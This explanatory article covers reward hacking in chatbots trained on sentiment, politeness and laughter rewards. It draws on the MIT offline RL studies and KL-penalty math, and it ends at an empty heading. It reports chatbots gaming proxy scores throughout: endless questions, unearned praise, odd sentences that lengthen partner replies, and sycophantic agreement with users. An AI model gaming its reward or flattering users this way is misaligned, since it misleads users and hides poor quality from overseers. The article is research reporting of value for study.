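# Reward hacking in dialogue systems: how training for positive sentiment makes chatbots over-polite, cheerful and sycophantic

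## Rewards, proxies and tone in dialogue systems

Reward hacking in dialogue systems happens when a chatbot trained to maximise a score learns to give replies that raise the score without improving the conversation. Researchers call such a score a proxy reward because it stands in for a goal that no program can measure directly. For example, a designer who wants good conversations may reward the chatbot for conversations that sound positive.

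Many of the proxies that designers have tried measure tone, such as how polite or upbeat the chatbot sounds or how pleased its users sound in reply. A chatbot trained on such a score can become over-polite, relentlessly cheerful or flattering, and can start agreeing with users who are wrong. Examples range from small research chatbots of the late 2010s to an update of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update in 2025 because it was too sycophantic, meaning too ready to please users at the expense of the truth or the users' own interests.

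### How a reward changes a chatbot

A chatbot of this kind starts as a language model, a neural network that has learned from a large body of text which words tend to follow which. The network assigns a probability to every possible reply to the conversation so far, and the chatbot draws its reply according to those probabilities. Reinforcement learning is a further stage of training that scores the replies the chatbot tries and makes high-scoring ones more likely. It does this by changing the policy, which is the rule that gives each possible reply its probability. The conversation so far is called the state, the reply is the action, and the score is the reward.

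In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) made an early attempt to use reinforcement learning to train an open-domain chatbot, which can talk about any subject. Chatbots trained only to imitate film subtitles tended to answer "I don't know" to almost anything, and two copies talking to each other could repeat "See you later" endlessly. Li and colleagues rewarded some of the usual signs of a good conversation because they could not write a formula for conversation quality itself. A reply scored well if it was unlikely to draw one of eight dull answers, differed from the same speaker's previous turn, and fitted what had come before. Two copies of the chatbot then talked to each other for up to five turns at a time, and training raised the probability of replies with high total scores.

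In *Polite Dialogue Generation Without Parallel Data*, Niu and Bansal (2018) rewarded a chatbot for politeness, using a classifier (a separate model that sorts texts into categories) to estimate the probability that a reply was polite. The classifier gave each reply a score between 0 and 1, and the program subtracted 0.5 to get the reward. A reply with a score of 0.9 therefore earned a reward of 0.4, and training adjusted the network in proportion to that reward to make the reply more probable. A reply with a score of 0.2 earned a reward of −0.3 and became less probable. Because the score covered the whole reply, the update did not identify which words were polite or take into account whether politeness suited the occasion. Over many repetitions, wordings that go with high scores become more common.

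### Why designers turned to sentiment

A user's rating is the obvious reward for a chatbot, but users rarely stop to give one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Implicit Feedback for Open Domain Conversation Generation*, noted that designers usually ask for a rating only at the end, so as not to interrupt the chat. A single rating for a whole conversation gives little indication of which reply earned it. An MIT group whose chatbots learned from users' sentiment and laughter also objected to manual ratings. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, said that feedback by button press does not scale, and Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, called manual rating "unnatural and cumbersome".

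Tone, by contrast, is present in every message. A sentiment classifier is a model that scores how positive or negative a text sounds. Once trained on labelled texts, it can score any number of new messages at almost no cost and without further human input. It scores only the wording, and its input does not include whether a compliment is deserved or a reassurance is true.

Shi and Yu (2018), in *Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems*, used such scores for a system that gives out bus information. Such systems are traditionally trained with a reward such as 20 points for a completed task, minus one point for each extra turn. Most of that reward arrives at the end, so training is slow. Shi and Yu added the user's detected sentiment as an immediate reward for each turn. Annotators labelled 517 turns by hand to build the detector. Of these, 254 were neutral, 253 negative and only 10 positive,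 because people are seldom excited about bus information. In that setting a sentiment reward mostly separates irritation from calm, so it is fairly safe to optimise, but in casual chat a system can raise the same sort of score much further.

A designer can measure sentiment in the chatbot's own reply or in the user's next message. The chatbot controls its own reply completely, so it can raise that score just by using nicer words, whereas it has to elicit the user's message. Sentiment in the user's message is a form of implicit feedback, meaning signals in how users behave (their tone, their laughter, the length of their replies) rather than ratings they give. Zhang and colleagues, who used the term more loosely to cover both places, scored the chatbot's candidate replies from very negative to very positive, alongside scores for stance and for keeping the conversation going. As a sample of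 success, they printed a simulated chat between two copies of the resulting chatbot. It opens with "What are you like?" and within a few turns the copies are exchanging "Thank you love", "You're the best!" and "I like you too". The chat lasted longer than one from an earlier system, which had got stuck on how much it hated something, but it is gushing and has no real subject.

The politeness chatbot was also rewarded for its own words, and the effect was mild. Two human judges rated replies to 300 film-dialogue contexts on five-point scales. Average politeness rose from 3.11 without the reward to 3.50 with it, while quality went from 3.42 to 3.54, a difference that was not statistically significant. Niu and Bansal noted that the reward could go wrong because many questions leave no room for courtesy. They joked that a chatbot asked for its name might answer "My humble name is XX if you would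 allow me to say so." They also tried a stricter version, in which a reply earned a positive reward only if it was politer than the chatbot's current best guess. This version gave worse replies, and they suspected that pressure to be as polite as possible leads to a few very generic, very polite sentences.

Shin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *HappyBot*, compared the two places directly. They first trained a sentiment classifier that was right about 91% of the time. With its labels they then trained a second model to predict, from a user's message and the chatbot's reply, the sentiment of whatever the user would write next; this one was right about 71% of the time, which gives some idea of how much harder it is to foresee a reaction than to read one. One chatbot learned from the sentiment of its own replies, another from the predicted sentiment of the user. Crowd workers rated the replies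 in 50 dialogues from 1 to 5:

| Training | Empathy | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.01 | 3.17 |
| Reward for the chatbot's own sentiment | 3.18 | 3.19 |
| Reward for the user's predicted sentiment | 3.33 | 3.59 |
| Replies written by people | 3.65 | 3.75 |

When a speaker described freezing in fear before a roller-coaster ride, the chatbot trained with the first reward replied "That sounds like a lot of fun!" and the one trained with the second replied "Oh wow! I bet you were scared." The imitation-only chatbot also mentioned fun, so the reward cannot be the only cause. Fifty dialogues is a small sample, and training used a predictor in place of real users, which was wrong nearly 30% of the time. The raters judged whether replies were empathetic, not whether anybody felt better afterwards. Shin and colleagues assumed, as a working hypothesis, that sentiment is a good approximation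 of whether people felt better.

Chatbots can also exploit rewards based on the user's reactions. In *Put Chatbot into Its Interlocutor's Shoes*, Su, Jhan and colleagues (2021) trained a chatbot to draw chosen reactions, such as joy or longer replies, from a second chatbot that played the user. During training with one partner, that partner's average reply grew from under four words to about ten, while the chatbot's own lines came to fit the conversation much worse. Su and colleagues concluded that the chatbot was producing "weird sentences" because these made the partner talk longer.

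### Reward hacking and the KL penalty

That last result is a simple case of reward hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines the term as improving a measured objective through its omissions and artifacts, without improving the intended outcome. This can happen without the chatbot intending to cheat, because training improves what the score measures, while qualities the score leaves out can get worse. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) includes the case in which a model learns to please its evaluators instead of doing its task, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists both sycophancy and wordiness as forms of reward hacking.

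The politeness experiment shows that such a gap existed before any training began. For comparison, Niu and Bansal built a system that could only answer with one of ten stock sentences, such as "thanks.", "no problem." and "interesting question." The classifier gave it an average of 0.93, the highest score of any system they tested, while the chatbot trained on that classifier scored 0.61. Human judges also found the stock-sentence system the most polite, but they gave it the lowest marks for quality. Training a policy only to maximise the classifier's score would have pushed it toward replies like these. Researchers call it over-optimisation when training continues past the point where quality rises with the score.

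The usual restraint is a KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler, after a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Designers keep a copy of the chatbot as it stood before reinforcement learning, the reference model, as a standard of normal language, and they subtract a cost from the reward whenever the policy moves its probabilities away from that copy. Training then maximises

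average reward − β × average of log(new probability / old probability),

where both averages run over the replies that the policy gives, "old" refers to the reference model, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain what happens without the second term: the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring reply. This collapse is a separate problem from reward hacking, since it would occur even with a perfect reward. With the penalty in place, the best policy spreads its probability over many replies.

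Its exact form follows from a short argument. At the optimum, no small shift of probability from one reply to another can bring a gain, so the quantity reward − β × log(new / old) must come out the same for every reply. Solving for the new probability gives

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the reading that Korbak and colleagues favour, the reference model is a prior belief about what to say and the reward is evidence that revises it.

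In a hypothetical example, a user writes "I failed my exam", and a sentiment classifier scores each of the chatbot's three possible replies from 0 to 1.

| Reply | Sentiment score | Old probability | New, β = 0.5 | New, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which exam was it?" | 0 | 60% | 32% | 4% |
| "I'm sorry, that must hurt." | 0.3 | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| "You're amazing, and you'll ace the next one!" | 1 | 10% | 39% | 88% |

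For β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the old probabilities by exp(0) = 1, exp(0.6) ≈ 1.82 and exp(2) ≈ 7.39. The products are 0.60, 0.55 and 0.74, and dividing each by their sum, about 1.89, gives the column in the table. The cheerful praise has gone from the rarest reply to the most common, but it does not replace the others completely. A policy that always praised would collect the full reward of 1 but incur a penalty of 0.5 × log(10), about 1.15, so it would score lower than the untrained policy. At β = 0.2 the penalty for always praising is only 0.46, and the optimal policy comes close to doing so.

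All three replies are grammatical and sound normal. The reference model would already have praised the user one time in ten, so a reader cannot distinguish the trained chatbot from the untrained one by reading a single conversation. Training changes how often each reply appears, so detecting the change requires counting replies across many conversations.

The formula also shows that a KL penalty strongly discourages language that the reference model hardly ever produces, but only weakly discourages replies that were already fairly common, as polite, cheerful and flattering replies are in ordinary human talk. Suppose a string of gibberish also scores 1, and the reference model gives it a probability of one in a billion. At β = 0.2 its new probability is still below one in a hundred million, whereas the praise, with the same score, reaches 88%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states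 the general result that, as β shrinks towards zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring replies among those that the reference model supports.

The choice of reference model matters as much as β. Some training schemes periodically replace the reference model with the latest policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives from the formula that k rounds of this have the same optimum as one round with β divided by k. In the exam example, two full rounds at β = 0.5 would bring the praise to about 77%. Actual training may not reach the optimum. In the paper's experiments, resetting the reference served the true goal better than lowering β, which the formula alone does not explain.

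In the early tone experiments, Jaques and colleagues at MIT trained their chatbots with a penalty of this kind. Niu and Bansal, and Shin and colleagues, instead combined the reward with continued imitation of human-written replies, which also keeps a chatbot close to normal language, though without as simple a formula. The penalised objective has since become standard. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), it has the same form whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check of correct answers, although the algorithms in use only approximate it.

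### Politeness, cheerfulness, praise and agreement

A tone reward might encourage at least four behaviours, though "sycophantic" is often used for all of them. Suppose a user writes, "I failed my exam. I hadn't studied, but studying never makes a difference anyway." A polite reply follows the conventions of courtesy: "I'm sorry to hear that; may I ask which subject it was?" A cheerful reply is upbeat whatever the news: "Never mind, tomorrow is a brand-new day!" Praise compliments the user or the user's work, and is flattery when the user has not earned it: "You are obviously brilliant." Sycophantic agreement endorses the user's belief in order to please, against the evidence: "You're right, studying makes no difference."

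Only the last of these replies contains a false statement about studying, and that statement would still be false in a flat or gloomy tone. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) places sycophancy at the boundary between social alignment (fitting in with the user) and epistemic integrity (holding to what one has reason to believe). Courtesy is also a way of fitting in with the user, but a reply can be courteous without being less accurate.

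The distinction also appears to exist inside language models. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) gave models simple sums and facts together with a user's claim about the answer. They counted repeating a false claim as sycophantic agreement if the model answered correctly when no claim was made, and repeating a true claim as genuine agreement. Exaggerated compliments such as "You are fantastic" counted as praise whether or not the answer was right. The researchers compared the models' internal activity with and without each behaviour to find a direction for each, then added or subtracted these directions while the models were answering. Each intervention strongly changed the behaviour it targeted and had very little effect on the other two. The team also found this separation in unscripted multi-turn conversations. A remedy for flattery may therefore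 fail to reduce false agreement.

People who read chatbot conversations make similar distinctions, but less sharply. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which 877 participants rated chatbots on statements such as "Showed excessive flattery". The ratings fell into three weakly to moderately correlated groups, named uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Participants judged chatbots less favourably for obsequiousness and more favourably for excitement, and had mixed views of uncritical agreement. Chatbots that scored as more sycophantic also tended to seem more empathetic, so it is hard to tell from a user's approval which of these behaviours produced it.

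The two kinds of sentiment reward affect the four behaviours differently. A classifier that scores the chatbot's own words will rate cheer and praise highly, but it would discourage a reply like "You're right, the whole course is a waste of time" because it sounds negative. If the score comes from the user's next message, the same reply may score very well, because people often sound pleased when someone takes their side.

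## The MIT chatbots trained on users' sentiment and laughter

In 2019 and 2020, a group at the MIT Media Lab used what real people had typed to train chatbots to draw happy, amused or talkative answers from their users. Shin and colleagues, by contrast, rewarded their chatbot for predicted reactions, and Su and colleagues had a second chatbot play the user. The MIT chatbots became noticeably polite and cheerful, but people who tried them rated them no higher than the original chatbots, and mostly lower.

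### The conversations and the seven rewards

The group first looked for signs of a good conversation that a program could detect in the text. Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*, put twelve chatbots on a website, where people chatted with them for at least three turns and then rated them on seven-point scales. The sentiment of the users' messages correlated with these ratings better than the standard automatic measures of the time did. Users wrote more positively in the hundred best-rated conversations than in the hundred worst, and many left after writing something negative.

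This correlation helps to explain why the group chose sentiment as a reward. But it came from chatbots that had not been trained to raise users' sentiment, so it might not hold after such training. Ghandeharioun and colleagues intended their measures for evaluating finished chatbots and advised taking precautions before optimising the measures directly. They added that when a chatbot talks to itself, exploiting sentiment "hurts ratings of the model", especially for the diversity of its replies.

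For the 2019 study, Jaques and colleagues put more than 40 chatbots online and collected 14,232 exchanges, each consisting of a user's message and a chatbot's reply. The chatbots differed in design and in the texts they had learned from, so the collection covered many ways of talking. The researchers did not have to decide in advance what to reward, because a program could go back over the saved conversations and score every reply. They settled on seven rewards and added them up with nearly equal weights:

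| Reward | What raised it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | A question word and a question mark in the chatbot's reply, worth half a point each | 0.16 |
| Laughter | "Ha" in the user's answer | 0.15 |
| Words elicited | A longer answer from the user | 0.15 |
| Sentiment | Positive wording in the user's answer | 0.14 |
| Sentiment transition | The user's most positive moment coming after the most negative one | 0.14 |
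| Similarity | A reply close in meaning to the user's message | 0.14 |
| Conversation length | More turns in the whole conversation | 0.12 |

The sentiment scores came from DeepMoji, a network trained on a large collection of tweets to predict which of 64 common emojis goes with a text. The researchers gave each emoji a weight, higher for happier ones, and scored each message by the weighted sum of DeepMoji's predicted probabilities. For instance, a message with a 60% chance of a smiling face (weight 1) and a 40% chance of a crying face (weight −0.5) would score 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

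Laughter and the two sentiment rewards made up about 44% of the weight. A chatbot could raise its scores for questions and similarity by itself, but the other five scores depended on the user. None of the seven rewards measured the tone of the chatbot's own words.

### Learning from a fixed set of conversations

The chatbots used offline reinforcement learning, which means they learned only from the saved exchanges and talked to nobody during training. The researchers chose this method for safety, because a chatbot that learns live from strangers may pick up whatever they teach it. They cited the chatbot that Microsoft deleted in 2016 after it turned offensive within a day. Training offline let them filter the conversations first and test the result before anyone else used it.

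They used Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each possible next word will eventually lead to and then favours the word with the highest estimate. Each estimate builds on the estimates for the words that could follow:

value of a word = reward now + γ × highest estimated value of any next word,

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Taking the highest estimate leads to overestimates when data are scarce. The chatbots had a vocabulary of 20,000 words, and the saved conversations contained only a tiny part of the possible word sequences, so many estimates were little better than guesses. Suppose that five possible next words are all truly worth 1, and that the network's estimates are 0.2, 0.7, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.8. The estimates are right on average, but the formula picks the highest and uses 1.8 to calculate the value of the preceding word. A program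 that can try out the overrated word will get a lower reward than it predicted and correct its estimate, but an offline program never gets that correction, so it comes to favour the wordings it has the least data on.

Jaques and colleagues countered this with a KL penalty. Their reference model was a chatbot that had only learned to imitate human conversations, and they trained a copy of it to maximise

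average reward / c − KL divergence of the policy from the reference model,

with c set to 2. Multiplying by c gives the penalised objective described earlier, with β = 2. At the optimum, one extra unit of expected reward therefore makes a wording exp(1/2), or about 1.65, times as likely as it would otherwise be, relative to its rivals. The penalty did more here than keep the language normal. The reference model had learned from far more text than the saved exchanges contained, so it steered the policy away from unnatural word sequences whose value nobody had measured.

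The researchers tried two versions of the penalty. One kept taking the highest estimate. The other, called Ψ-learning, replaced it with a softened average that gives more weight to words with a higher probability under the reference model. If the reference model gave all five words in the example the same probability, the softened average would be about 1.07 instead of 1.8. As a further precaution, the researchers could run the value network several times with random parts switched off and keep the lowest estimate.

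### From endless questions to good wishes

Without the penalty, the chatbot asked a question in every turn and made every sentence the maximum length. In a sample that Jaques and colleagues published in 2020, it answered "hey, what's up?" with a reply that began "where did you get??" and continued to the length limit. When the user agreed to talk, it asked "where did you say to me?" The question reward explains much of this behavior, since any question word together with a question mark earned the full point, even if the sentence made no sense. The sample also contains the fragments "that sounds so exciting" and "you are so good", so the chatbot may have favored pleasant words even without the penalty, though not in grammatical sentences.

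The chatbot trained with the penalty answered the same greeting with "hey, i hope you have a great day and i wish you the best." The user thanked it and called this very sweet, and the chatbot replied that it was excited to meet new people. Its replies are ordinary English, but people usually wish each other a great day when they part, and the chatbot did so at the start and did not answer the user's question. The user's thanks would probably earn a good sentiment score, but people give thanks for a kind wish out of politeness, whether or not they are enjoying the conversation.

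After training, the researchers noticed that the chatbots' language had become more polite, cheerful and supportive, and they began counting typical phrases to measure the change. The tone changed even in chatbots trained without a sentiment reward. The one rewarded only for users' laughter became the most supportive and cheerful of all, and the one rewarded for the number of words users wrote in reply became very polite. This is probably because friendlier replies in the saved conversations had drawn more laughter and longer answers as well as happier ones, so several different rewards reinforced the same kind of reply.

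Ninety people then chatted with the trained chatbots and rated them. Jaques and colleagues reprinted the ratings in the appendix to the 2020 paper, next to those of the reference model. Every other chatbot in the table learned from a single reward with the KL penalty. "Manual votes" means the buttons users could press to mark a reply up or down. The last column is the sum of the ratings for quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. Each figure is a mean of 45 ratings with its 95% confidence interval.

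| Reward | Quality (1–7) | Empathy (1–7) | Sum of five ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 3.11 ± 0.41 | 3.45 ± 0.47 | 18.59 ± 1.76 |
| User's sentiment | 2.47 ± 0.32 | 3.23 ± 0.55 | 15.40 ± 1.49 |
| Questions | 2.29 ± 0.37 | 2.60 ± 0.41 | 14.71 ± 1.63 |
| Conversation length | 2.20 ± 0.40 | 2.48 ± 0.45 | 13.57 ± 1.84 |
| Manual votes | 2.14 ± 0.38 | 2.42 ± 0.46 | 13.00 ± 1.65 |
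| Words elicited | 2.11 ± 0.32 | 2.55 ± 0.46 | 13.70 ± 1.44 |
| Sentiment transition | 2.02 ± 0.31 | 2.84 ± 0.48 | 13.60 ± 1.63 |
| User's laughter | 1.96 ± 0.38 | 3.20 ± 0.55 | 12.98 ± 1.60 |
| Similarity | 1.93 ± 0.34 | 2.52 ± 0.48 | 12.43 ± 1.75 |

The sentiment chatbot has the highest quality score of the trained chatbots, but its lead is small compared with the uncertainty, and its interval overlaps even that of the lowest-scoring one, the similarity chatbot. The gap to the reference model is clearer, since every trained chatbot's quality interval lies wholly below the reference model's except the sentiment chatbot's, which just reaches it. The laughter chatbot, the most cheerful of the group, scored more than a full point lower than the reference model on quality but only a quarter of a point lower on empathy, so users may still have felt its warmth while finding its conversation worse.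 Jaques and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote to the 2019 paper that training had not improved quality over the reference model.

### The larger study of 2020

The second study had more than three times as much data. Jaques and colleagues collected 46,061 exchanges and removed profanity, one-character messages and other invalid input, which left 45,179. They also chose the rewards more carefully. They computed about thirty candidate scores for the saved replies and kept those that were higher for upvoted replies than for downvoted ones. Conversation length, one of the 2019 rewards, failed this test.

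Eight rewards remained. The user's sentiment, the user's laughter, the chatbot's own sentiment and its questions each had a weight of 0.10. Two measures of similarity to the user's message and two penalties for repeated words, one within a reply and one across the conversation, each had a weight of 0.15. The researchers tried three sets of weights and chose this one by talking to the resulting chatbots. They also saved each chatbot at three stages of training and picked the best version by hand, which gave some protection against over-optimisation.

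Eighty workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, chatted for at least six turns with each of several chatbots and rated them. The table shows the results for the chatbots trained on the combined reward. Its last two columns, votes and positive reactions, are in standard deviations from the average. Votes are upvotes minus downvotes, and positive reactions are the sentiment and laughter in the users' messages.

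| Training | Quality | Diversity | Sum of five ratings | Votes | Positive reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 2.65 ± 0.46 | 4.05 ± 0.52 | 16.03 ± 1.93 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| Q-learning, no penalty | 1.30 ± 0.19 | 1.15 ± 0.13 | 8.70 ± 0.97 | −0.16 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning with KL penalty | 2.23 ± 0.44 | 2.65 ± 0.41 | 12.18 ± 1.59 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Ψ-learning with KL penalty | 1.98 ± 0.44 | 2.30 ± 0.42 | 11.30 ± 1.63 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

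The penalty made a large difference. Without it, the chatbot's diversity score was close to 1, the lowest possible. Chatbots trained with the penalty drew more positive reactions than the reference model did from people who had taken no part in the training conversations, but the same people gave them lower ratings and fewer upvotes. The 2020 paper gives no confidence intervals for votes or reactions, so the size of this divergence is uncertain.

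The fall in quality is also less certain than it looks, because the reference model's interval, 2.19 to 3.11, overlaps those of both penalised chatbots. The intervals for diversity and for the sum of the ratings do not overlap, so it is safe to conclude that training did some harm. Diversity fell more than any other rating. For Q-learning with the penalty, it accounts for 1.40 of the 3.85 points lost from the sum. Empathy also fell, from 3.08 to 2.28, even though the reward favoured positive language.

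Jaques and colleagues attributed the result to repetition. They found that the trained chatbots repeated themselves more than the reference model did, and suspected that, with so little data, the policy had narrowed to the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards in the saved exchanges. The reward weights support this explanation, because repetition increased even though penalties for it made up 30% of the total reward.

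The group also trained eight chatbots on one reward each. The chatbot rewarded for its own sentiment scored 1.90 ± 0.45 for quality and 1.88 ± 0.52 for diversity, the lowest of the eight on both. The one rewarded for the user's sentiment scored 2.60 ± 0.49 and 2.90 ± 0.50, and its quality was the highest of the eight and almost equal to the reference model's. The two quality intervals overlap slightly, but Shin and colleagues' earlier comparison also found that rewarding the user's predicted sentiment worked better.

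Users' reactions alone would reverse the ranking. The chatbot rewarded for its own sentiment drew the most positive reactions of the eight chatbots, 0.14 compared with 0.05 for the one rewarded for the user's sentiment. People tend to respond pleasantly to pleasant words, even when the conversation is dull. The chatbot trained only to avoid repetition got the highest sum of ratings, 15.48, and the highest empathy rating, 3.65. The two sentiment chatbots got 3.20 and 3.23 for empathy. The intervals are wide, but the ratings provide no evidence that rewarding positive sentiment is the best way to make a chatbot seem empathetic.

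### Exploitation or success

The researchers said that a chatbot that asks endless questions "trivially" exploits its reward, but they mostly counted the polite and cheerful language as a success, because the chatbots had learned to draw positive responses from real people. In 2020 they defended this result by arguing that some applications need language that is "appropriate, positive, and polite", even if some users then enjoy the conversation less. A company that runs a help line might well accept that trade and could use the same method. The work also improved on earlier offline methods, since the penalised chatbots received significantly better ratings than the unpenalised ones.

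The ratings also support a less favourable view, that the good wishes were reward hacking, like the endless questions. The rewards were supposed to stand in for good conversation, but according to the 2020 paper they "proved insufficient to achieve higher human quality ratings". A score that rises without any gain in what it stands for meets the definition of reward hacking given earlier. On this view, the two behaviours differ mainly in how easy they are to spot. A question like "where did you say to me?" is obviously a failure, while a friendly sentence looks like a good reply until the chatbot has produced many of them.

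Repetition explains the fall in quality better than cheerfulness does. Among the eight single-reward chatbots, the two with the least diverse replies also had the lowest quality. One was rewarded for its own sentiment, but the other was rewarded for similarity of meaning, which has nothing to do with tone. The chatbot trained on users' sentiment kept more of its diversity and lost almost no quality. Cheerfulness and repetition are still connected, because a reward for sounding positive gives a kind sentence the same score the tenth time as the first. Neither study compared cheerful and neutral chatbots that repeated themselves equally often, so we can't tell whether cheerfulness itself lowered quality.

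The evidence of reward hacking is therefore strongest for the chatbot rewarded for its own sentiment. Its language became more positive than the reference model's, but its diversity fell by more than half and its quality score dropped to 1.90. The 2020 evidence is weak for the chatbot rewarded for users' sentiment, although its quality did fall in 2019, when it had less data to learn from.

Neither study tested sycophancy. Raters chatted about whatever they liked and judged the chatbots on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. The researchers did not introduce false claims to see whether a chatbot would endorse them, or check its answers against the facts. They counted phrases such as "you're right", but a count does not show whether the user was right. These chatbots could barely keep to a topic, so their agreement would have meant little. The studies provide evidence about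 politeness and cheerfulness, but not about whether the same rewards would make a more capable chatbot agree with its users' mistakes.

### Training against a copy of itself

If the repetition came from having too few saved conversations, a chatbot that produces new conversations during training should repeat itself less. Several of the same researchers had already built one. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2019) had a chatbot talk to a fixed copy of itself for three turns each and scored its replies. They kept the conversations short because longer ones tended to wander off topic. One reward was the sentiment of the chatbot's own words, again measured with DeepMoji. The others favoured questions and similarity to the partner's message, and penalised repetition and toxic language.

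They compared two training methods. REINFORCE, the older one, adjusts the policy word by word. Their own method, VHRL, also adjusts an earlier step, in which the network samples a list of numbers that works as a plan for the whole reply. Neither method penalized the policy for moving away from the reference model.

A chatbot trained with REINFORCE and rewarded for asking questions quickly found one question and repeated it. Its ratings for quality, fluency, diversity and relatedness added up to 11.23, the lowest of the ten chatbots compared. A chatbot trained with VHRL on the same reward scored 15.48, the highest. Whether a chatbot exploits a reward can thus depend on how it learns as well as on what the reward measures. The chatbot that repeated its question also had the longest conversations of the ten, so ranking the chatbots by chat length, which the researchers used as a sign of engagement,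 would have put the lowest-rated one first.

The chatbots rewarded for their own sentiment did not collapse in this way. On the seven-point scale, they scored 2.80 for quality and 3.90 for diversity with REINFORCE, and 2.72 and 4.32 with VHRL. The offline chatbot with a similar reward later scored only 1.88 for diversity. The comparison is rough because different people rated the two sets of chatbots and the training differed in other respects, but it fits the explanation that the offline chatbots had too little data.

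Saleh and colleagues also trained chatbots on all five rewards at once, reasoning that conflicting goals are harder to exploit than one. The weights were 0.5 for avoiding repetition, 0.25 for questions, 0.15 for sentiment, and 0.05 each for similarity and toxicity. In a separate round of ratings, the reference model's scores added up to 14.27. The REINFORCE chatbot, whose language had become more positive and less toxic, got 13.84, and the VHRL chatbot got 14.49. The paper reports no confidence intervals, and differences this small could easily be due to chance. An offline chatbot from the 2019 study, rated in the same round, got 11.17.

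The sample conversations show the tone changing. When a user told the VHRL chatbot trained on sentiment about reading books and cycling around Boston, it answered "i'm so excited for you!" The user thanked it, and it added "you're a good person", though nothing in the conversation had earned that praise. The chatbot trained only to avoid toxic language replied "you're cute" when told "you're so stupid". A few samples cannot establish how common such replies were, but they suggest that penalizing hostility can also produce unearned praise.

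To check whether the lower toxicity score reflected a real change in behaviour, the researchers gave the chatbots 10,000 test messages and counted swear words in the replies. The reference model swore in 1.5% of its replies, and training cut that rate by more than two-thirds. They did not run a matching count of compliments or cheerful phrases for the chatbot trained on sentiment.

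## Counting polite, supportive and cheerful phrases after training

Jaques and colleagues at MIT wrote three lists of phrases, for politeness, support and cheerfulness, and checked whether each reply from their offline chatbots contained any of them. They called these counts post hoc metrics, meaning measures that researchers apply to a chatbot's output after training and that are not used in the training reward.

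### The lists and a worked count

| List | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | 8 | "please", "thanks", "may I", "I'm sorry", "have a great day" |
| Supportive | 26 | "you're right", "you're not alone", "it will get better", "keep your head up" |
| Cheerful | 10 | "glad", "happy", "excited", "really nice", "the best" |

The supportive list is long partly because many entries appear twice, for instance as "you're right" and "you are right".

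A word like "great" is far more common than "if you don't mind", so the raw counts are hard to compare. The researchers converted them to z-scores, which give the distance from the average in standard deviations. For example, if chatbots used a polite phrase in 10% of replies on average, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, a chatbot that used it in 18% would score 2. On this scale, the chatbots trained with the KL penalty were more polite, supportive and cheerful than those trained without it. But z-scores only show how chatbots compare with each other. If polite phrases were rare in all of them, a chatbot could score 2 by using one in 2% of replies when the average was 1%.

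The 2019 paper prints a short conversation with one chatbot of each kind, and both conversations open with the same greeting from the user. The penalised chatbot gave three replies, which score as follows:

| Reply | Polite | Supportive | Cheerful |
|---|---|---|---|
| "... i'm glad to see you, and i'm so happy that you're not alone" | | "you're not alone" | "glad", "happy" |
| "i'm sorry, but i'm glad to see what you think." | "i'm sorry" | | "glad" |
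| "that's really nice to me" | | | "really nice" |

A reply counts at most once per list, even if it contains several phrases from that list. All three of the penalised chatbot's replies counted as cheerful, one as supportive and one as polite. The unpenalised chatbot scored zero on all three lists. It twice said "that sounds so exciting", but the cheerful list includes "excited" and not "exciting".

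### Where the count goes wrong

The unpenalised chatbot also told its user "you are so good", which is on none of the lists. In 2020, Jaques and colleagues added a fourth list for compliments, with entries such as "you're the best" and "i like you". With this list, the count would have included "you're a good person", the unearned praise from the self-play chatbot, but not "you are so good". The zeros in the worked example therefore show only that the unpenalised chatbot did not use the listed phrases.

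Other phrases count when they shouldn't. The penalised chatbot's "i'm sorry, but" counts as polite although the chatbot has nothing to apologise for. "I'm not happy" would count as cheerful, and so would "the best route to the airport". The lists also overlap: "have a great day" is on the polite list and contains the cheerful word "great". A chatbot that only learns to say this more often will score higher on both lists, which could look like a general change of manner.

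The most serious fault of phrase counting as a measure of sycophancy is that it counts "you're right" whether or not the user is right. A rising count could mean that the chatbot has become more sycophantic or better at recognising correct statements.

The researchers also wrote the lists after seeing the output, which inflates the counts for chatbots whose habits they had noticed. Suppose two chatbots are equally cheerful, but one tends to say "glad" and the other "delighted". A researcher who has mostly read the first one's conversations will put "glad" on the list, and the count will make that chatbot look more cheerful. Researchers usually avoid this by writing the list from one set of conversations and counting phrases in another.

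### What a better measure needs

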